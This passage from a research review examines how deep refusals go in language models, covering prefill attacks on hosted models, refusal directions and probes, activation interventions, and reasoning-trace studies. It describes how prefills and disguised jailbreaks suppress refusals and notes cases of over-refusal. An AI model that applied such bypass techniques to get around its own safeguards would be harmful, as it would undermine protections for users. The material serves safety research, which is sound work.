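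|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No, retired June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No, retired November 30, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, until retirement on January 22, 2027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes |
| Claude 4.6 and later, Claude Mythos Preview | No, the request returns an error |

Other companies also host Claude models and set their own retirement dates, so an older model may last longer elsewhere.

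Where Anthropic's service accepts prefills, it rejects any that end in a space or line break, so the tester sometimes has to move the cut by a token. If a request includes a prefill and also turns on extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, the service turns the thinking off without returning an error. A tester who overlooked this would wrongly believe they had measured the model with its reasoning. A separate field in the response shows why it ended, and one possible value is "refusal". A script that searched only the response's text could miss those cases.

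Newer models allow one exception. When a model declines partway through a response, a developer can sometimes pass the unfinished text to a substitute model using a single-use token from the service. The text must match what the first model wrote, so a tester can't use this method to measure how the substitute responds to a harmful answer of a chosen length.

Developers can still write complete earlier turns for Claude, but Anthropic doesn't class these as prefills. A test built on them would measure something different, because the model would begin a new turn after a new assistant header, which tends to restore refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A newer model tested this way could look better than an older one that had to continue from the middle of a sentence.

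Rejecting prefills removes an easy way to bypass a hosted model's refusal. It doesn't change how the model would continue from a harmful start that arose another way, such as from an unusual request or an unlucky sample. For Claude 4.6 and later, outsiders can no longer measure that behavior with $R(d)$ and would have to rely on tests run by Anthropic or by others to whom it gives special access.

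## Measurements inside the model, by layer and position

A prefill test can show that a model continued a harmful answer, but not whether it stopped detecting the harm or detected it and continued anyway. With open weights, researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations, and can study refusal depth across both layers and token positions. Most use a refusal direction, a probe, or both.

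### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the method that most later studies follow. They gave each of 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, which include the assistant header. Write $a_i^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ on request $x$, $H$ for the harmful requests and $B$ for the harmless ones. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

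$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a_i^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Each combination of layer and position gives its own direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues changed the activations along each candidate and kept the one that affected refusals most while changing little else. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

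To score a new activation $a$, a researcher projects it onto the direction by computing $a \cdot r / \|r\|$. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. At one layer and position, two harmful requests have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless requests have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the refusal direction is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (3, 2) then scores

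$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$$

The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. The new request scores just below the midpoint of 3.9, so it is slightly closer to the harmless group.

Some studies use the cosine instead, which also divides by the activation's length. It is 1 when the activation points exactly along the direction and 0 when the two are at right angles. Here the cosine is almost 1 for the harmful average, 0.99 for the harmless average and 0.94 for the new request. The new request therefore scores as less harmful than the harmless average, although its projection lies between the two groups. Studies that use different measures can rank the same requests differently.

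### How a probe differs

A probe also computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, but its weights come from training on labelled examples. The most common kind is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to predict the labels as well as possible, so $w$ may point in a different direction from $r$. For example, a larger sample could have the same two averages as before, but with a standard deviation within each group of 1 for the first number and 4 for the second, perhaps because the second mostly reflects the length of the request. The refusal direction still gives the second number more weight. A good probe gives it little weight, because it divides each difference in averages by the variance, which produces weights of 3 and 0.25.

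Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. If the numbers in the example are independent and normally distributed, the refusal direction has an AUC of 0.86 and the best probe has an AUC of 0.99.

Both methods can pick up any difference between the two sets of requests, including punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the scores largely reflected which token came last. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to end differently from harmless ones, part of the apparent harm signal comes from those endings.

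Closely matching the wording of harmful and harmless requests is a good way to control for surface features. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses requests worded so similarly that a probe for surface features had an AUC of only 0.54. On the same requests, a harm probe on one component of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, reached 0.99, so wording does not account for the signal, at least in that model.

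### From layer to layer

No single layer is best in every model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) takes candidate directions from every layer and from the last five tokens before the response. It then finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests have the least similar activations, and chooses the candidate that best makes one kind of activation resemble the other at those layers. The method doesn't use the model's output text, so it also works on models that refuse in unusual words. How the similarity between harmful and harmless activations changes across layers varies greatly between models. In Gemma-2-27B-IT the similarity is unusually high, which could make a good direction hard to find.

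The two kinds of request differ most where similarity is lowest, but the difference could come from recognising harm or from preparing a refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these by splitting each layer into its two parts, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes each token's activation separately. Each part adds an update to the activation.

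They trained probes on the updates to find out which part carries more information about harm. To measure refusal, they applied the model's final output step to the activation before and after each update. This gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$. With $R$ for a set of refusing tokens and $C$ for a set of complying ones, the evidence for refusal is

$$\text{RES} = \log \sum_{v \in R} e^{z_v} - \log \sum_{v \in C} e^{z_v}$$

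If an update raises this quantity by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective "refusal writing" is 2.

Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models of 1 billion to 27 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Attention updates separated harmful from harmless requests better than MLP updates did in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. But in all 18 tuned models, the MLPs did more of the refusal writing, most of it near the end of the network. Training did not consistently make harm easier to detect, but it increased the MLPs' refusal writing in every pair. The median share of positive writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. So the base models could already distinguish harmful requests, and training mainly strengthened the link between detecting them and refusing.

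Refusal writing was also concentrated at the start of the answer. In six Qwen models with reasoning turned off, the MLPs' total there had a median of 13.9, compared with −1.5 for attention. The same concentration appeared when the models reasoned first. This fits the early peak in divergence curves, but Weng and colleagues sampled no positions after the start of the answer, so they did not measure how much refusal writing remains once a harmful answer has begun.

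The layer at which writing seems to occur is less certain. The final output step fits the activations of the last layer, so it may not turn an early layer's representation of an upcoming refusal into refusal words. The writing would then appear to happen later than it does. Weng and colleagues also measured base and tuned models at different positions in their main comparison. When they used the same input and position for six pairs of models, they still found the increase in MLP writing, but its distribution over layers varied between models.

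*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) found that in four models, attention also supplied the main signal separating harmful from harmless requests, but some MLPs worked against the refusal direction. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns a direction in the middle of the network and the other concerns the words the model is about to produce.

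Three Ouro models that Azizi and colleagues tested show a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing. These recurrent-depth models normally run their layers four times. A probe detected harm almost as well after one loop as after four, but the refusal direction after one loop was still quite different from the final one.

| Model | Harm probe AUC, one loop | Harm probe AUC, four loops | Cosine between the one-loop and four-loop refusal directions |
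|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.41 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.49 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.84 |

When Azizi and colleagues scored the one-loop activations along the four-loop direction, the AUC fell to 0.88 for Ouro-1.4B, 0.89 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.97 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Much of the information was therefore present early, but not along the direction that the later stages of the model would use. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction after one loop was closest to its final form, also lost the least refusal behaviour when it ran fewer loops. This pattern comes from only three models, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is larger than the other two, so size could also explain it.

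### Whether harm and refusal are separate signals

Aligned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A direction computed as the difference between average activations on the two kinds of request therefore mixes recognizing harm with preparing to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately. They take a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the formatting tokens after it.

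Their best evidence comes from changing activations. In one test, they ask the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction can change its answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they add that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

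Other papers have measured the angle between the harm and refusal directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that the change in activations accompanying refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. In that model, the separation by harm was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change accompanying refusal grew towards the output. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These cosines are small but not zero. For comparison, two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

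A small cosine between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence that refusal depends on something other than harm. An earlier version of Kwon's analysis found a cosine of about 0.1 and concluded that refusal used a separate feature. But the model had also refused many harmless requests with alarming words, which had shifted the "refusal" direction towards alarming wording. Kwon then varied harm and wording separately. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests, with or without alarming words, compared with 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of the ordinary ones. Harm was therefore the main influence, and Kwon withdrew the earlier claim. Zhao and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem because the two directions affected the model's behaviour differently.

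There may also be more than two signals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because a request was unclear. The directions differed, but adding any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites earlier work that found families of directions that can produce refusals.

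A model's representation of harm also has topic-specific components. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a harm direction for each of 11 topics, subtracted the part shared with general harm, and added the remainder to the activations of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of requests the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1%. A model's judgement of harm therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse, even when that judgement changes a lot.

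### Using a direction to compare models

Developers often retrain or merge open models, and testing each new version by generating and judging responses takes time. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Refusal Alignment Score that needs no responses from the version under test. Its procedure, SafeVec, takes refusal directions from the official version of a model, at the last token before the response. It then gives other versions plainly harmful and disguised requests, and averages the cosine between each version's activations and those directions over a fixed range of layers, such as 22–30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

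Let $d$ be the drop in this average compared with the official version. Huang and colleagues rescale $d$ using versions whose attack success rates they already know, so that a value near 1 is typical of a version that fulfils most harmful requests. The score is

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(d - 0.75)}}$$

The score is 97.7 when there is no drop and 22.3 when $d = 1$. Every official version therefore scores 97.7 by design. In the behavioural test, however, the official Gemma-3-4B fulfilled 23.0% of harmful requests and the official Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 10.6%. The score measures change from a reference model and doesn't measure how safe that model is.

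Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 versions they had kept out of the calibration. It had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that each version did not fulfil, and it put 83% of pairs in the right order. The 18 included versions whose makers had deliberately weakened their refusals, and such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to achieve. For the six Gemma versions, the ordinary correlation was 0.994, but the rank correlation was 0.771, with an interval from 0 to 1.

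The underlying cosines can also be close when behaviour is very different. Two Llama versions averaged 0.064 and 0.074 on plainly harmful requests, but in the behavioural test the first fulfilled 93.9% of harmful requests and the second 28.1%. Huang and colleagues reasonably recommend using the score to decide which versions to test more thoroughly. But it is a poor measure of depth across token positions, because SafeVec takes its reading before the response begins. A refusal one token deep could score as high as one that returns after several hundred tokens.

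### Readings partway through an answer

To test whether harm remains detectable further into a response, Zhang and colleagues took readings at regular intervals along harmful and harmless answers. At each point they compared the activation of the last token so far with that of an assistant header they inserted there. For training, they sampled 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, every 25 tokens up to 500, which produced about 600,000 examples.

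A probe on the header tokens classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly across the model families tested. Always answering "harmless" would have been right about two thirds of the time. Probes on the last generated token did worse at every layer. The word "assistant" in the header often gave the clearest reading, and an inserted line break gave a much weaker one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to refusal training, which uses many examples of a header followed by a refusal. This is plausible because the header comes just before the model selects how to begin its response, whereas a token in mid-sentence mostly has to support a prediction of the next word. But comparing tokens doesn't test the role of training. If base models gave equally clear readings at the same tokens, the difference would need another explanation.

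The accuracy was measured on fewer than 60,000 independent cases, because the 60,000 validation examples come from 3,000 conversations and neighbouring snapshots of a conversation share most of their text. But the probe also worked on harmful answers from other collections, so it had not just learned the peculiarities of its training set.

Ordinary generation has no header in the middle of an answer, so a reading taken at an inserted header describes the model after someone has altered its text. The last generated token is a closer guide to the model's state while it is writing. The header result therefore shows that a model can detect the harm in its own answer when the format prompts it to, even at depths where it would otherwise almost never refuse. The same clear signal may not be available during ordinary generation.

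### Harm still detectable in requests that the model fulfils

Kwon read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. Kwon trained the probe on plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca, then tested whether the models refused the harmful requests, first without a prefill and then with a short, agreeable opening as the prefill.

| Model | Refused, no prefill | Refused, with prefill | Harm probe AUC | Average harm score of fulfilled requests |
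|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.998 | 0.907 |

The last column is on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful requests that the model refused without the prefill averaged 0.966, and harmless requests averaged 0.055. The requests it went on to fulfil therefore scored just as harmful as the ones it refused.

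The prefill could not have lowered these scores, because a model of this kind processes text from left to right and nothing in the response can change the activations of the request before it. Kwon makes the same point and treats the strength of the original reading as the finding. The reading is somewhat related to behaviour. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful requests and fulfilled 29, and the harm score predicted which ones it refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words did not predict refusal.

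Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the near-perfect separation. In their plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations from harmful and harmless conversations are mixed together immediately after the request, where Kwon's probe made almost no errors.

Differences between the requests explain most of the conflict. AdvBench requests state a harmful aim openly, and Alpaca instructions are about everyday tasks. Zhang and colleagues used WildJailbreak, whose adversarial requests disguise their aim. Kwon's probe also did much worse on XSTest, which is harder because its harmless requests sound harmful. Its AUC there was 0.79, and the harmful requests had an average score of only 0.49. After retraining on more varied harmful requests, the probe flagged 64% of alarming but harmless requests, up from 12%.

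Unlike a prefill, a disguise changes the request that the model reads before it answers. *HARC* found that successful adversarial prompts suppress the harm and refusal directions before the response starts. Kwon cites work by Shravan Doda in which probes at the final token missed many disguised requests because the evidence was at earlier tokens. Among the disguises that Weng and colleagues tested, the harm signal was weakest for ReNeLLM, which wraps the request in another task. PAIR and AutoDAN left more of the harm signal in place, but the refusal writing was still weak.

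The plots also exaggerate the disagreement. They compress activations with thousands of numbers into two dimensions, and the accuracy printed on them is based only on those two dimensions. Points that overlap in the plots may be easy to separate in the full space. So Kwon's result holds for plain requests, and Zhang and colleagues' plots suggest that disguised ones are harder to separate at that position, but don't show how much harder. Harm becomes easier to detect at inserted headers as the answer gets longer, presumably because the answer contains undisguised harmful text.

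### What interventions add

Even a perfect probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Refusal rates alone can't show what the model represents internally. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that when an attack lowers the refusal rate, the model may have lost its representation of harm, or may have kept it and stopped acting on it. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second calls for repairing the link between recognition and refusal. The paper's attempt to distinguish the two with a probe failed its checks, and the paper reports only behaviour.

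Researchers can test for a causal link by changing part of the computation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, a probe at layer 16 detected harm with an AUC of 0.946, yet skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful help in six cases. Six cases are few, but they show that accurate detection of harm at a middle layer doesn't guarantee a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, likewise conclude that a model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it in its late layers.

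Such experiments need controls, because almost any disturbance can interrupt an answer. When Azizi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking after a single loop, the refusal gap rose from −0.17 to +0.22. With a random direction of the same length, the gap was −0.05, so the choice of direction mattered. In two other Ouro models, the same change produced more refusals but did not make them more selective, since refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased by similar amounts.

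Kwon first tried to restore refusals after a prefill by replacing the activation at the start of the response with the average for harmful requests. This restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did using the average for harmless requests, because either replacement interrupted the harmful answer. Without the harmless average as a control, the first result would have been misleading.

Adding only the harm direction was a more specific change. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. The rates for individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the harm direction look either stronger or weaker than random. When Kwon computed the harm direction from a separate set of requests, the figures were 42% and 13%.

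Kwon then varied the positions within the response, defined here as the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the direction over the first half, which ends after roughly the seventh of those 18 tokens, brought refusals back to 42%, about as many as adding it over the whole response (41%). Adding it over the second half brought refusals to only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone brought them to 9%. When Kwon left out the prefill's own tokens, refusals stayed at 3% or below. The experiment covered only about the first two dozen tokens, so it doesn't show what happens at later positions, such as position 500.

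A single direction captures only part of what distinguishes a refusing model from a complying one. Kwon also took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied after the prefill. Adding this difference over the first half of the response restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random change of equal size restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the figures were 69% and 2%. On harmless requests with a prefill, refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose only from 12% to 18%.

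These results show where a change can bring refusal back, but not whether the prefill had suppressed some safety mechanism or simply given the model text to continue. To find out, Kwon prevented the early response tokens from attending to the prefill. The refusal rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. The refusal rate was 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, and 4% when Kwon blocked later response tokens from attending to the prefill.

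Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no refusals for the prefill to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill cut the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The drop was nearly the same in the 7-billion-parameter base model. The prefill therefore works mostly through a language model's general tendency to continue existing text, much as Lyu and colleagues' theory of autoregressive consistency would predict. Safety training also has an effect, because when the block lowered the probability of the harmful continuation, about eight times as much of that probability moved to refusal words in the aligned model as in the base model.

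The full set of these experiments covers only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a prefill left 24% of refusals intact, and blocking attention did not clearly restore more. Kwon also counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which can misclassify responses. This hardly affects the basic prefill result, because 45 of 48 non-refusals in a sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B contained coherent harmful content. But after Kwon added the harm direction, many of the remaining non-refusals were evasive text that gave no real help, so the 42% probably understates how often the change made the model safe.

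The position of a change also affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. Adding the harm direction only to the response gave refusal rates of 48% on harmful requests and 12% on harmless ones. Adding it to the request as well raised these rates to 58% and 40%, probably because it made the harmless requests themselves register as harmful.

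## Studies of models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so if it writes an 800-token trace and then declines at once, the refusal starts at position 801 of the response but position 1 of the answer. After a harmful prefill in the trace, the model can still open its answer with a refusal, while a harmful prefill in the answer replaces that opening, so the two test different things. Whether the model refuses may be settled once it has read the request, during the trace, or at the switch to the answer.

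### Whether the trace changes the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used 2,446 requests and four open models to test whether refusal depends only on the request or also on the reasoning trace the model writes. They sampled up to five traces per request and five answers per trace, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific help). They compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a request with the average standard deviation of scores for answers that shared a trace.

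| Model | All answers to a request | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop comes from sample size, but the trace also affects the answers to some requests. If every answer had a 10% chance of full compliance whatever the trace, the standard deviation would still average about 0.27 over 25 answers and only 0.17 over five. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to come from sample size alone. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek Llama model also each had at least 32 requests where answers differed widely between traces but hardly at all within one, which would almost never happen by chance.

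But the outcome is often predictable from the start of the trace. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the activation of the first trace token in four open models, and it predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The identity of that token was a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60. Probes on the request were weak over most of its length and improved sharply near the end. The first-token probe's balanced accuracy was 76–88%, so the rest of the trace may still affect the outcome.

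### Resampling from part of a trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence to find which sentences settle the outcome. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. If all ten answers agree, the sentences before the cut have probably settled the outcome. The team did this for two models, with 32 requests each, chosen because the trace had made a large difference.

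In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of scores fell sharply over the first few sentences, and often after just one. For one request about identity theft, five opening sentences with similar meanings led to average scores between 0.00 and 0.98. Openings that described the request as someone else's question mostly led to refusals, and those that took on the task as the model's own more often led to help. On such requests, the refusal depends on an opening sentence that the user may never read. The same five sentences had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made both by training smaller models on about 800,000 samples from its large R1 model, so they may have learned the same associations from it.

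In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread fell more gradually. This could be because the model deliberates more or because the two sets of requests were different. The published examples for the DeepSeek model are plainly harmful, such as the identity theft request. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a question about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm and a request for a post against surrogacy. The spread might fall more slowly in any model for debatable requests like these. The models also differ in size and training, as Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

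Ri and colleagues ran a related test on a broader set of harmful and harmless requests. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0.19 when 95% of them agree. With only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning seldom changes the outcome. But the measure only reflects agreement among answers from the same cut. If the model has to answer as soon as the trace is cut, those answers could agree and still differ from the one it would have given after the full trace.

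Ri and colleagues also ran a more direct, sentence-level test. Three commercial models labelled each sentence of the reasoning traces as leaning towards refusal, towards help or neither. Depending on the model, 15–34% of traces switched between refusal and help at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. A model can therefore appear to weigh up a request in its trace when the outcome is already fixed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

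The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests for which the reasoning trace mattered, while Ri and colleagues averaged over many requests that a model would nearly always refuse or nearly always fulfil.

### Refusal scores along the trace

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also follow refusal through the trace without resampling. For *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last layer's activation at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model refused and everyday requests that it answered. They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the request to the end of the trace, which gave each position a refusal score between 0 and 1.

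In poorly aligned models, including the two DeepSeek models above, the score rose, levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned relatives, and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed ones that close the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop a "refusal cliff". In better-aligned models, such as the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

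Yin and colleagues interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. The probe can't establish that, because every refused request in its training set was harmful and every answered one was harmless. A high score during the trace may therefore mean only that the model still recognises the harm. The cliff appears when the model fulfils a harmful request, and the training set had no examples of that. The probe was also trained only on the final position, so its readings are less reliable in the middle of a trace than at the end.

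The evidence from interventions is stronger. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the model answer, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often, so longer reasoning seems to have weakened refusal in these models. They also looked for attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. This suggests that some heads work against refusal, but the attack success rate doesn't measure whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests.

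Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, instead found that the refusal signal drops at the start of the trace. They compared three DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families and projected each pair's activations onto refusal directions from the chat model. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had partly similar projections until the response began. At the first response token, the chat model's projection stayed high while the reasoning model's fell. The gap widened by 189% of the average projection size for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

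By that point, however, the two models had usually written different words. A chat model typically begins with the refusal, while the DeepSeek models nearly always begin their trace with a casual filler word, even when they go on to refuse. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the difference in wording, and a low projection at the first token doesn't mean that the model will help.

The opening of a reasoning trace still affects what follows. When Yang and colleagues started the trace with one to eight tokens about safety, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to between 4% and 11% for the Llama model, and from 49.2% to between 16% and 28% for the 7B Qwen model. Longer openings weren't consistently better. With the eight-token version, the Llama model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4%, so some of the added safety came from refusing more requests in general.

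Ri and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations of traces that ended in refusal and those that ended in fulfilment, relative to the spread within each group. Unlike in the studies above, the distance was large at the first token, smaller in the middle and large again at the end.

| Work | What the measure compares | Pattern along the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Each position with refused harmful and answered harmless examples | Rises, levels off, then drops at the closing tokens |
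| Yang and colleagues | A reasoning model with a chat model from the same family | Drops at the first token |
| Ri and colleagues | Traces that end in refusal with traces that end in fulfilment | High at both ends, lower in the middle |

All three patterns could occur in the same model. For example, a cliff that occurs only when the model is about to help would separate the two groups of traces at the end and produce the late rise that Ri and colleagues found. Running all three measures on the same responses would show whether this happens.

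### Turning thinking on and off

Users of Qwen3 can switch the reasoning trace off, so the same weights can be tested with and without it. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and measured the share of final answers that were unsafe. The last column covers only requests that received a final answer in both modes.

| Size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Change on requests answered in both modes |
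|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes but not at 8B (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the trace, the unsafe rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points. This comparison is less even because responses with a trace have more text in which harmful content can appear.

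*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,128 harmful requests and found partly different results. Thinking made Qwen3 riskier at 0.6B and at 235B, the largest size, but safer at middle sizes. Some of the conflict may come from the scoring, though the two studies also used different requests. Gao and colleagues graded how dangerous and how practical each answer was on scales from 0 to 3, while Latif and colleagues asked whether it gave any substantive harmful help. An answer that became vaguer with thinking on could therefore get a safer grade from Gao and colleagues but still count as unsafe for Latif and colleagues.

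Neither comparison shows what happened to harmless requests. Ri and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless requests, sampling 32 responses to each with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to fulfil more requests of both kinds. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, and no model improved on both sets.

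The higher unsafe rates that Latif and colleagues found could therefore come from a greater willingness to answer anything rather than a worse ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring the over-refusal rate in each mode would help settle this. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, defines separate attack success and over-refusal rates for thinking on and off.

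### Training stages of OLMo 3

Latif and colleagues also tested 12 released versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with separate training branches for direct answers (Instruct) and for reasoning (Think). Each branch goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table gives the unsafe rate of final answers on two benchmarks.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
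| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Think branch was less safe at both stages, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the branches also differed in training data and objectives. The Think training data could have been worse for learning refusal, and the objective alone may matter a great deal. Among the RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, a far wider range than the gap between the two branches. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the base model on the same requests and final answers, and add reasoning traces for only one.

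DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and neither final model was as safe as the Instruct version had been after supervised fine-tuning.

### Training models to reason about safety

Developers can also train a model to use its reasoning trace to check a request against safety rules. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for this, deliberative alignment, in 2024. They first train the model on examples in which a model recalls written safety rules and reasons about them. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that takes safety into account. Latif and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training a model to deliberate about safety can make it safer.

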